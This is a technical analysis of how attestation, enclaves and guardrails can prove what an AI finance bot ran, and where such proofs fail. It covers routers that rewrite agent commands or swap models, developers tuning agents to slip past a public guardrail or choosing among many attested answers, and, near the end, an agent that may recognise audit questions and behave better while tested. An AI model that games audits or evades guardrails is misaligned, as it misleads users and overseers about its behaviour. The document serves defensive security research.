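Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke one way of joining attestation to a connection, and not attestation itself or the hardware beneath it. Van Lare is answering news coverage that suggested a deeper problem, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). As a vice-president at Anjuna, which sells enclave software, Van Lare has a commercial interest in this distinction. It is still sound, because the researchers assume that the hardware is trustworthy and their own remedy is another form of attestation.

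Van Lare's remedy is less convincing. He recommends attesting each enclave first, releasing a shared secret only to those that pass, and using that secret to build the connection. A relaying machine could not authenticate because it would lack the secret. But somebody still has to deliver the secret over a channel that ends inside the right enclave, so that step has the original problem. If the secret later leaked from an enclave, whoever obtained it could impersonate the service, perhaps for longer than with a key that serves one connection. Van Lare's statement that this class of attack "simply doesn't apply" is therefore too strong.

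### What a relaying machine can change

A relay attack matters less to someone who mainly wants to detect tampering if the enclave also signs its answers. Suppose another machine has the enclave's connection key and sits between the user and the finance bot. The user sends the savings question *x* with a fresh nonce *N*, and the enclave signs a commitment to Hash(*x*, *N*, *r*), where *r* is the answer.

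| What the relaying machine does | Protected connection only | With a signed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the question and answer | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |
| Changes the question on the way in | Unnoticed | Commitment doesn't match |
| Changes "a few percent" to "half" in the answer | Unnoticed | Commitment doesn't match |
| Writes its own answer without asking the enclave | Unnoticed | No valid signature |
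| Repeats an old answer to the same question | Unnoticed | Commitment doesn't match |
| Changes the answer and signs it with the enclave's stolen signing key | Unnoticed | Unnoticed |

If the client relies on the connection alone, it will accept anything sent by a machine that can complete the handshake with the leaked key as the enclave's output. With the commitment, the user loses privacy but can still detect a changed answer.

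This fallback works best if the enclave uses separate keys for its connections and its receipts. If it uses the same key for both, one leak defeats both protections, which is another reason for Tsyrulnikov's rule that a receipt key should sign nothing else. Even separate keys are not fully independent, because both are in the same enclave's memory and a side channel that reveals one may reveal the other.

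If each answer gets its own attestation document, as in the design by Jin and colleagues, there is no receipt key to leak, and someone who steals only the connection key can't get AWS to sign a false answer under the right measurement. The commitment would still have to cover the question and a nonce.

### Checking before sending or after receipt

A commitment can only be checked once there is an answer, and by then the question has left the user's computer. Xie and colleagues call this "verify-after-receive". Their router, AEGIS, uses "refuse-before-send" instead.

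The AEGIS client sends the enclave a fresh nonce, and the enclave returns a document covering the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate. The client checks the nonce, the hash and the pinned measurement. If all three match, it sends the question over the connection that uses that certificate. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

Xie and colleagues tried four abuses on an ordinary router and on AEGIS:

- rewriting a command that an agent is about to run;
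- replacing a software package with a malicious one that has a similar name;
- making such changes only when a chosen trigger appears;
- copying passwords and access keys from the traffic.

All four abuses succeeded on the ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked them all. The last one shows most clearly why checking first matters, because a signature from the model provider could reveal a rewritten command after the fact but couldn't undo the theft of a password.

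The order also matters for agents that act before an answer is complete. Suppose the finance bot can trade, and the first chunk of its streamed response is an instruction to sell $500 of the user's index fund. A router changes the amount to $20,000. If the only signature is at the end of the stream, the agent may make the trade before the client can check the final hash and detect the change. In AEGIS, the encrypted connection protects each chunk as it arrives, so the client rejects an altered chunk before the agent can use it.

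AEGIS does not sign its answers, so a signature cannot protect them if its connection key leaks. Its document covers a nonce and a certificate, much like the sixth binding, but the client checks the document before sending anything. Xie and colleagues also used ProVerif, but their security claims rest on the assumption that the enclave's secrets do not leak.

A protected connection also doesn't prove to anyone else what the enclave sent. Both ends hold the same encryption keys, so an auditor can't tell whether the enclave wrote the answers in a saved conversation or the user made them up. Signing the answers solves this, because the user can't forge the enclave's signature.

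| | Check before sending | Check after receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the question from the wrong machine | Yes, unless the connection key leaks | No |
| Protects the first chunks of a stream | Yes, unless the connection key leaks | Only with signed checkpoints |
| Detects a changed answer after the connection key leaks | No | Yes, unless the signing key leaks too |
| Gives an auditor something to check | No | Yes |

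The two approaches work well together. A trading agent could verify the enclave before sending the question, use the early chunks for harmless steps such as looking up a price, and wait for the signed commitment before placing an order. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request, and checking a signature takes a few more at most, so most of the delay comes from waiting for the answer to finish.

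## When the attested program calls outside models and tools

In the implementation by Jin and colleagues, all the language models that the finance bot uses run outside its enclave. GPT-5.1 writes the answers, and *f* calls it over the internet. The content-safety guardrail uses Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, which *f* calls through the router OpenRouter. The fact-checking guardrail depends on outside models and web searches. The measurement covers the code that makes each call, but not the model that answers.

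Moving the models into the enclave would be difficult. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-5.1. Llama Guard 3 is public, but its eight billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, which would fill the memory of the server in the demonstration.

### One request with a cheaper model

Suppose the bot uses the content-safety guardrail, and a company that hosts Llama Guard 3 for OpenRouter quietly switches to a smaller model to save money. A user asks the savings question *x*, and the agent drafts reckless advice.

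1. *f* sends the draft to OpenRouter and asks for Llama Guard 3.
2. OpenRouter forwards the request to the hosting company.
3. The smaller model labels the draft "safe", although Llama Guard 3 would have labelled it "unsafe". The company still writes "Llama Guard 3" in the reply's model field.
4. *f* reads "safe", releases the draft as the answer *r*, and gets an attestation document covering Hash(*x*, *r*).

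Every check passes because AWS signed the document, nobody changed *f*, and the user holds the same *x* and *r* that *f* hashed. The model field does not help, because whoever sends the reply can write any name in it.

The notation *r* = *g*(*x*, *A*) hides this dependence. If *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are the replies from outside services, a fuller version is

*r* = *g*(*x*, *A*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ).

The measurement fixes *g*, and the commitment fixes *x* and *r*. Neither covers the *y* values, even though one *y* value determined whether the user would see the advice.

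Jin and colleagues point out that the source code of *f* lists every outside service, and they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust those services. This approach is honest, but the decision is hard because the source code can name OpenRouter without naming the company that runs the model behind it. If the router lets *f* request a particular host, there is less uncertainty, but *f* still relies on the router to comply.

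### What TLS and certificate pinning add

The enclave's traffic passes through the developer's server, so without encryption the developer could intercept the call to OpenRouter and answer "safe" every time. TLS prevents this if the encrypted connection starts inside *f* and *f* checks that the certificate belongs to OpenRouter's host name. The list of certificate authorities that *f* accepts has to be part of the measured image. Otherwise, the developer could add their own authority and issue a false certificate.

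An ordinary check accepts a certificate from any public authority on the list, so an attacker who compromises one authority can impersonate the service. Pinning the service's own key removes that risk. Xie and colleagues chose not to pin providers' keys in AEGIS, their enclave router, because a routine key change would stop all requests until the operator rebuilt the image and published a new measurement. A developer could instead pin the authority that normally issues the service's certificates. The program would then trust one authority instead of many, and this should break less often than pinning the service's key.

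Jin and colleagues write that TLS and pinning can prove that *f* called the genuine API. These checks do prove that the reply came from a machine holding OpenRouter's or OpenAI's key, but they don't establish which model produced it, what instructions the service added to the prompt, or which settings it used.

The developer may also be able to influence the genuine service's responses, because *f* uses the developer's account. If the service lets customers save default instructions or register a modified model, the developer could change the bot's behaviour from the account page. A reviewer of *f* should therefore check that each request states its model and settings in full.

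### Search results and other tools

The fact-checking guardrail, Loki, splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each one. TLS can show which search company returned the results, but the company doesn't vouch for the pages it finds. Somebody promoting the new token could publish a dozen articles praising it, and the guardrail might count them as confirmation even though nobody had tampered with anything in transit.

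Tools with a flexible destination are riskier. If the private agent can choose the address of a "search" service, the developer can set up a website with a valid certificate and return whatever results suit them. The measured code should therefore list the permitted addresses, at least for the tools the guardrail uses.

Tsyrulnikov proposes including separate hashes of the tool results in receipts. An auditor with copies of the results could use these hashes to confirm what the guardrail received, but not whether the results were true.

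### How AEGIS limits a router

AEGIS keeps plain text away from the router's operator by forwarding messages inside an enclave. The code there follows two rules.

The first is to forward the body of every message unmodified. The enclave only replaces the client's router credential with the operator's credential for the provider and drops any headers that aren't on a fixed list. Unlike many routers, AEGIS doesn't translate between providers' formats, because attesting a program that rewrites messages would show only that the program ran. The client would still have to work out whether each rewrite was faithful.

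The second rule is to send requests only to addresses fixed in the measured image. The operator's server can choose a provider only by name, and the enclave looks up the address itself. The prototype had three valid choices, so the server controlled at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of the destination per request. The client had already reviewed all three addresses. If a provider replies with a redirect, the enclave returns it to the client without following it.

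The four attacks that AEGIS blocked in testing all require plain text, which the operator no longer has. Xie and colleagues also tried to substitute a model by setting the server's record to a different model name from the one in the client's request, but the provider still received the client's choice. These tests confirm that the interfaces behave as designed against attacks that the designers chose.

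AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program adds 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for 2.0 milliseconds of the delay. The delay grows with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes, which could matter for images. Opening an attested session adds a one-time delay of 12 milliseconds.

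AEGIS requires nothing new from model providers, so it works with existing services, but Xie and colleagues have to assume that the provider and its model are honest. For OpenRouter, one of the three services they connected to AEGIS, that assumption also covers routing. AEGIS delivers the request to OpenRouter intact, and OpenRouter then reads it in plain text and chooses where to send it.

### Evidence from unofficial model services

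Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). These services sell access to well-known models through their own accounts, often in countries where the official provider doesn't operate, and don't disclose where they send requests. Zhang and colleagues found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 academic papers. By the time of writing, four had shut down.

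Researchers tested three of the services in late 2025, with eight models at each. One test used LLMmap, which sends a model a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the advertised model only loosely.

In a trial on endpoints the researchers controlled, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 would fail by chance on average. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that the service substituted a cheaper model. Two services that claimed to sell Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one that claimed to sell GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5.

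The method can also identify the wrong substitute. At two services, it matched the model offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But accuracy on a hard mathematics contest was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's, and a model that small should have done much worse. GLM-4-9B therefore probably wasn't answering the contest questions, though the mismatch is still good evidence that something differed from the official GPT-5.

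The largest difference in accuracy came from a model that passed the identity test. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three unofficial ones, a gap of up to 47.21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unofficial services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. The three scores might also be similar because the services share a supplier or software, as 11 of the 17 services run on the same family of open-source programs.

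This matters for the finance bot because even proving the model's identity wouldn't guarantee that the model performs normally. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a separate audit of reasoning effort that doesn't need a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

The audit provides little evidence about the services the bot uses. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter because it discloses its routing, and they used the official services as the baseline. Their results are evidence against assuming that a reseller is honest when nobody can check it.

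### A later audit

Besides looking for injected code, Wu and colleagues compared their 20 routers with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in October 2026. They asked questions that the genuine models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-priced routers differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more.

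A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so price is a weak guide. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and accuracy, but three services were too few to rule one out.

The results also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of router and model, seven gained or lost a warning. At one router, the gap for GPT-6 Astra fell from 18.4 percentage points to 0.8. At another, which had matched the official service, a gap of 24.8 points appeared. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. The researchers never measured how often the official service would get a different result when compared with itself.

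Five routers reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments in which services measure text) than the official service did for identical requests. Either a hidden prompt or inflated token counts would explain the difference. *f* could count the tokens it sends and flag any response where the reported number is much higher. This would catch a careless service, but a dishonest one could report the expected number.

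### Testing a model's identity by statistics

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper test. Models differ in which number, letter or colour they pick most often from a list. The tester sends five prompts asking for such a pick, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted source.

For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a probability *p*ⱼ of seeing a difference at least this large if both sources behave alike. The method then combines the *J* results:

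*T* = (1/*J*) Σ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)],

*p* = ½ − arctan(*T*)/π.

A very small *p*ⱼ makes its term very large, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. For example, suppose one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5. The four add nothing to *T*, which is about 63.7, and the combined *p* is 0.005, strong evidence of a difference. Averaging the five values would give 0.4.

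Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and found that the substitutions were clearly distinguishable from honest service. For the four models whose costs they calculated, the 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and more than 99.5% of decisions were correct.

An honest service can also fail the test if it changes a setting or adds a system prompt, so a failed test doesn't prove substitution. This is tolerable for *f*, since an undisclosed prompt is worth knowing about.

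Replacing only some of the answers is harder to detect. Wu and colleagues simulated this to evaluate their own test, mixing real answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from cheaper models. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test raised a warning.

| Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
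| GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

A router could send a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and almost always pass the test. Even these figures overstate how well the test detects substitution, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines a subtler substitution, in which the provider runs the right model at lower numerical precision to save memory. Trained classifiers identified the version correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues also examined Model Equality Testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin. It measures how much two sets of completions differ, then repeatedly shuffles completions between the sets to see how often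 chance gives a difference as large. The method had little power to detect lower precision in smaller models. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute.

Log probabilities, the model's scores for each word fragment, give a stronger signal. But Cai and colleagues found small differences in them even between machines running the same model, and many services don't provide the scores.

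All of these tests need a trusted reference. A verifier can download Llama Guard 3 and run it as the reference. For GPT-5.1, the only reference is OpenAI's own service, so the tests can expose a dishonest router but not a substitution that OpenAI has made from the start. A verifier could detect a later change by comparing new results with ones stored in earlier months.

A service can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *f* could make this harder by mixing the tests with real requests from the same account, though a request to pick a colour would still stand out among questions about savings.

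### Ways to extend the chain

The next table applies four methods to the cheaper classifier in the traced request.

| Method | Would it expose the cheaper classifier? | What the verifier newly has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attested model server | Yes, if the measurement also fixes the weights | The makers of its processors, the security of the site, and whoever reviewed the serving software |
| Signature from the hosting company | No | The company's honesty and its care with the key |
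| Proof of the TLS transcript | No | A third party that doesn't collude with the developer |
| Statistical test | Probably, after enough requests | The reference copy, and that the service treats tests like other requests |

**Attested model servers.** The hosting company could run Llama Guard 3 in an enclave with a protected GPU, and *f* could check the enclave's attestation document before sending the draft. The source of *f* would include the enclave's expected measurement and a hash of the weights, such as the one Tinfoil's Modelwrap produces. The user would still compare only one measurement, because the measurement of *f* would cover both the check and the expected value. Each update to the classifier would require a new version of *f*.

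Persuading providers to offer the service and publish enough of their software for review is likely to be a bigger obstacle than speed. When Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on a single GPU with 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, about 3%. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar chain for routers, in which AEGIS would forward requests only to another attested router, but their prototype doesn't do this.

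If OpenAI signed hashes of each request and reply, for example in the AEX format, *f* could detect any change a router made to either.

In the traced request, however, the company that made the substitution would also be the signer, so it could sign the false model name. Wu and colleagues make the same point about billing, where a signature on a token count doesn't show that the count is correct. The signature could still help in a dispute, because the company couldn't later deny having named Llama Guard 3.

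**Proofs of TLS transcripts.** A saved TLS conversation with OpenAI proves nothing to outsiders, because the developer holds the same keys as OpenAI and could have forged it. The TLSNotary protocol solves this by giving a third party, often called a notary, a share of the client's key. The client and the notary must then carry out the encryption together. The client commits to the transcript before it has enough of the key to forge one, and the notary can then sign that commitment. Similar methods are called zkTLS, after the zero-knowledge proofs that let a client reveal part of a transcript and keep the rest private.

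Such a proof would help a developer who runs the agent outside any enclave and wants to show that a reply came from OpenAI's server. The user would have to trust that the notary and the developer weren't colluding. The proof would add little for the finance bot, because *f* itself takes part in the TLS connection, and its measured code can include a hash of the reply in the commitment. In both cases the evidence shows only which host sent the text, so it wouldn't reveal a switch to a cheaper model on the same host.

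For this bot, the classifier is the best place to start because its weights are public, it makes the decision that the developer advertises, and an attested server could run it at a modest cost. *f* should withhold the answer if that server fails its check. There are fewer options for GPT-5.1. *f* can connect to OpenAI directly, which removes the router, and run occasional statistical tests to look for changes, but the user still has to trust OpenAI about which model wrote the advice.

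## What a valid proof leaves open about safety and truth

Suppose every check on the finance bot's answer passes, AWS and the other trusted parties are honest, and OpenRouter ran exactly the model that *f* requested. The user then knows which program handled the answer, but not whether the advice is good. Asad and colleagues make the same distinction for AMD's reports, describing a measurement as "an identity, not a behavioural assertion".

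### How often the guardrail is wrong

Both guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested make frequent mistakes. In the table, precision is the share of items with a given label that deserved it, and recall is the share of items deserving that label that got it.

| Guardrail | Kind of item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
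| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe items, and about 13% of the items it passed were unsafe. Loki caught 81% of the false items but rejected 39% of the true ones.

The 13% depends on how much unsafe material the test contained. The Llama Guard figures fit together only if about 22% of the items were unsafe, which is probably far more than an ordinary finance bot would produce. If a share π of an agent's answers is unsafe before the guardrail sees them, the share among the answers that pass is

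0.46π / (0.46π + 0.89(1 − π)).

Suppose a bot writes 10,000 answers, of which 100 are unsafe. The guardrail blocks 54 of the unsafe answers and passes 46. It also blocks 1,089 of the 9,900 safe answers, about 20 for every unsafe one it catches, and passes the other 8,811. About 0.5% of the answers users see are therefore unsafe.

| Unsafe before the guardrail | Unsafe among answers that pass |
|---|---|
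| 1% | 0.5% |
| 22% | 13% |
| 50% | 34% |

In every row, the guardrail roughly halves the odds that an answer is unsafe (0.46/0.89 ≈ 0.52). A valid proof assures the user of this reduction, but it doesn't show which row applies, because that depends on the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.

### Results for newer guardrails

Several studies tested Llama Guard 3 and its competitors on other material. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guardrails and general-purpose models on public safety benchmarks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 guardrails on 5,000 sets of prompts, reasoning and answers. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) used guardrails to filter medical questions. In the table, "8B" means eight billion parameters.

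| Test | Model | Unsafe items missed | Safe items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 8B | 46% | 11% |
| Hu | Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | Under 33% |
| Hu | ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | Under 33% |
| Hu | GPT-5.4 mini (general-purpose) | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| TRACE, final answers | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Medical questions | Llama Guard 3 1B | Under 2% | 6.4% |
| Medical questions | ShieldGemma 2B | Under 2% | 1.3% |

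A developer can now do considerably better than Llama Guard 3. On the final answers in TRACE, the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 66%, compared with 86% for Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard. At the error rates in the table, a pass from YuFeng-XGuard would cut the odds of an unsafe answer about eightfold. But TRACE is an artificial test. Three AI models voted on the correct labels, and 45% of the answers were unsafe, partly because two of the four models that wrote them had been altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests.

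The medical results show how much a guardrail's accuracy depends on the subject. ShieldGemma stopped nearly all the harmful medical questions, but a larger version missed half of Hu's harmful items, many of which fall outside the four kinds of harm ShieldGemma covers. Wu, Chen and colleagues describe a case in finance where OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard mistook a harmless overview of investment products for unqualified financial advice. The finance bot's developer would need to test a guardrail on financial questions before quoting any error rate to users.

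Even with good figures, the best choice depends on the cost of each kind of error. Hu scores a model by

*R* = (1 − π) × (share of safe items blocked) + πλ × (share of unsafe items missed),

where λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Among the open general-purpose models, OLMo-2-7B blocks few safe items but misses 54% of the unsafe ones, while Qwen2.5-32B blocks more and misses 9%. If 5% of answers are unsafe and both errors cost the same, OLMo has the lower cost, 0.12 against 0.18. If a miss is ten times worse, Qwen wins by 0.22 to 0.36. Somebody asking about their life savings would presumably want the second kind of guardrail, and a matching measurement doesn't show that the developer chose it.

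False web pages can also mislead a fact-checking guardrail, as described earlier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with cameras that sign their pictures. Someone can photograph an AI-generated image on a good monitor, and the camera will sign the result as a genuine photograph. According to the paper, recording an AI detector's verdict on a blockchain provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth", and the same applies to a signed answer from Loki.

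### Agents built to pass the guardrail

Those error rates come from answers that were not written to get past the particular guardrail, but a malicious developer can produce answers that are. The guardrail's source must be public for the measurement to be useful to the user, so the developer can run a private copy and adjust the agent until the answers they want get through. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof.

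Against such a developer, the miss rate could be far higher than 46%, and a pass might give the user no information. TRACE gives some idea of how fragile guardrails are. One kind of disguise, not designed for any particular guardrail, cut even the best models' scores by more than half.

Jin and colleagues recommend that users demand proof of a "best-practice" guardrail, which the community would identify through research, shared benchmarks and deliberate attempts to break it. This should drive out the weakest guardrails, but it would also let every malicious developer practise attacking the same one. Frequent updates would make that practice less useful, but each update changes the measurement and needs a new review.

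A secret guardrail would be harder for the developer to study, but the user couldn't read it either. A third party could vouch for the guardrail's quality and send it to the enclave encrypted. The developer could still submit drafts and see which ones the enclave released, so *f* would have to limit the number of attempts.

### Flaws in the measured program

A flaw in *f* can let an answer avoid the guardrail. For example, an agent that could run commands might get an attestation document for text that the guardrail never checked. Jin and colleagues propose accepting only non-executable prompts, but this doesn't fully prevent the problem, because OpenClaw, the agent software in the demonstration, is built to use tools, and a prompt can direct how it uses them.

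In a stricter design, the guardrail would record the hash of each text it approves, and the code that requests attestation documents would request them only for texts whose hashes were recorded. A reviewer could confirm both rules by reading *f*.

*f* calls Llama Guard 3 over the internet, through a server that the developer controls. The developer can't alter the encrypted call but can block it. If *f* treated a missing reply as approval, the developer could bypass the guardrail without changing the measured program. *f* therefore has to withhold the answer whenever the guardrail doesn't respond.

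### Showing only the convenient answers

A developer can also mislead the user by choosing among genuine answers. A developer who wants the user to buy the token can submit the user's question to *f* 20 times, receive 20 answers with valid documents, and deliver the most enthusiastic one. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the developer can attach the same nonce to every run. The hashes all match, because the enclave did give that answer to that question.

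Repeated attempts also weaken the guardrail. If a reckless draft has a chance *q* of passing, the chance that at least one of *k* drafts passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Drafts | Guardrail that misses 46% | Guardrail that misses 10.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 95% | 43% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 89% |

The formula assumes that the guardrail's errors are independent. Similar drafts will tend to get the same result, so the real chance probably rises more slowly than the formula implies, unless the developer deliberately varies the drafts.

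If a client requires a proof with every answer, the developer can't attest only the harmless ones. The developer could still produce 20 answers, each with a valid proof, and choose which one to send.

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to its entries, but it doesn't ensure that they were complete and accurate when written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the records of an AI agent. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

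*Notarized Agents* (2026) moves record-keeping to the services that an agent calls, which issue receipts for its actions. The log's operator can still omit some receipts from its replies, and an empty log may mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted elsewhere. The paper suggests compulsory periodic "heartbeat" receipts but leaves the problem unsolved.

**Counters.** According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), completeness is simple where one trusted counter numbers every action, because the last number is the total. *f* could number the answers in each conversation and include the number in the commitment. If the answer to a user's first question were numbered 14, the user would know that 13 others existed. But a Nitro enclave has no permanent storage, so its counter would reset after a restart. The developer could also start 20 enclaves from the same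 image, and each would produce its own answer number 1.

Without a trusted counter, an auditor can estimate the total number of actions by comparing incomplete logs. Suppose one log contains 80 actions, another contains 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 60% of the actions in the first, so its 60 entries suggest about 100 actions in total, although the two logs together show only 92. This works only if the logs lose entries independently. In the paper's tests with two telemetry logs alone, the estimated range contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. A developer who hides answers chooses which ones to hide, so the method is better suited to accidental losses.

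A private connection would help more than any of these. If the user encrypts the question to a key held by one attested enclave, the developer can't read it and so can't put it to another enclave. *f* could be written to answer each nonce only once and to stop after the guardrail had rejected a few drafts. The developer also couldn't read the answers to choose among them. This would suit a web app, but not the Telegram bot, whose developer sees every message.

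### The case for the proof

Without a proof, a developer can mislead users simply by advertising a guardrail and never running it. A proof requires the developer to run the guardrail, so misleading users takes the extra work of evading it or selecting among its results.

This matters most for careless developers. Jin and colleagues expect AI coding tools to lead many new people to build public agents. A developer who skips the guardrail to save money, or misconfigures it, isn't writing answers to defeat it, so its published error rates are a reasonable guide to what users gain.

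Proofs also make advertising claims comparable. Two bots advertised as giving "fact-checked answers" may check facts in quite different ways, but if they have the same measurement, they run the same guardrail code. The comparison covers only that code. With Llama Guard 3 as the guardrail, one bot might show users unsafe answers 0.5% of the time and the other 34%, because their private agents differ.

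Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A badge with only the word "verified" would encourage users to make that mistake. Naming the guardrail and its error rate on relevant questions would be more honest.

### Attesting test results

An enclave can also run a safety test and sign the result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect such a result to each later answer:

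1. The model's provider may first have an enclave compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions.
2. The provider sends the model to an enclave in encrypted form, and an auditor does the same with the test. The enclave runs the test, then signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A transparency log stores the signed result.
3. Another enclave loads the model for users and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

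The provider never sees the test questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. The audit gives the user evidence only about the model's average behaviour. On one benchmark, the prototype's compressed Llama 3.1 model produced toxic output in 2.4% of cases. A user with a valid proof would learn that rate, but not whether the answer they received was toxic.

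Test results for a compressed model also may not hold for the full version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could test the compressed version and deploy the full one. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, while the full model scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. Other settings may explain part of that gap, but safety scores could also differ between the two versions.

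The prototype generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of the graphics processor, but the prices they list, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, differ by a factor of about 48. The lower figure matches the cost of using an ordinary processor without an enclave. Protected graphics processors should remove most of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) report less than 11% overhead for common operations on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100.

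PAL\*M attests to how a model was made as well as how it scored, with signed statements covering operations such as dataset preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression, evaluation and chat sessions. Training data is often too large for protected memory, and training software reads it from disk in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the software reads it and combines the hashes with a method that gives the same result in any order.

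A buyer could use this to confirm that a provider fine-tuned a certain model on a certain dataset. Someone still has to decide whether that dataset was suitable. In PAL\*M, a trusted authority gives the verifier reference values for acceptable properties. Allen and colleagues point out that no generally effective method exists for finding a backdoor in a model's weights, so even complete knowledge of a model may not rule one out. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, so stolen hardware keys would undermine these statements like any others.

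### Auditing the private agent

The finance bot's agent is secret, and no outsider can test it in advance. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to audit secret code. One enclave builds a program from its source and signs the source's hash *h*, the hash *c* of the build settings, and the finished program's measurement *m*. A second enclave audits the same source and signs *h*, *c*, the audit's settings and the verdict. The verifier checks that *h* and *c* are the same in both statements and that *m* matches the running program, and so learns what the audit found without seeing the code.

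How much a verdict tells the user depends on the audit that produced it. A formal proof can establish a property under stated assumptions, whereas random testing shows only that nothing failed during that test. Imamura also notes that a developer can run many audits and publish the favourable ones, which is the same selection problem as with answers. The user or a standards body should therefore prescribe the audit and its settings beforehand. Imamura's prototype only creates audit certificates, using a security scanner for Python code.

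The method also works for secrets that don't need to be built, such as a prompt. An auditing enclave could ask the bot's agent *A* several hundred financial questions and sign the share of reckless answers together with the hash of *A*. When *f* later loaded the agent, it would compute the same hash and include it in the commitment. The user would then have an estimate of π, the figure missing from the guardrail calculation, and could detect whether the developer had replaced a careful adviser with a reckless one.

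The estimate would still have weak points. The agent might recognise the audit's questions and behave better than usual, so the questions should stay secret and resemble real ones. GPT-5.1, which writes the answers, runs outside the enclave and could change after the audit. If 2 of 400 test answers were reckless, the user would know that the agent rarely gives such advice, but would still have to judge whether to put $20,000 into the token.
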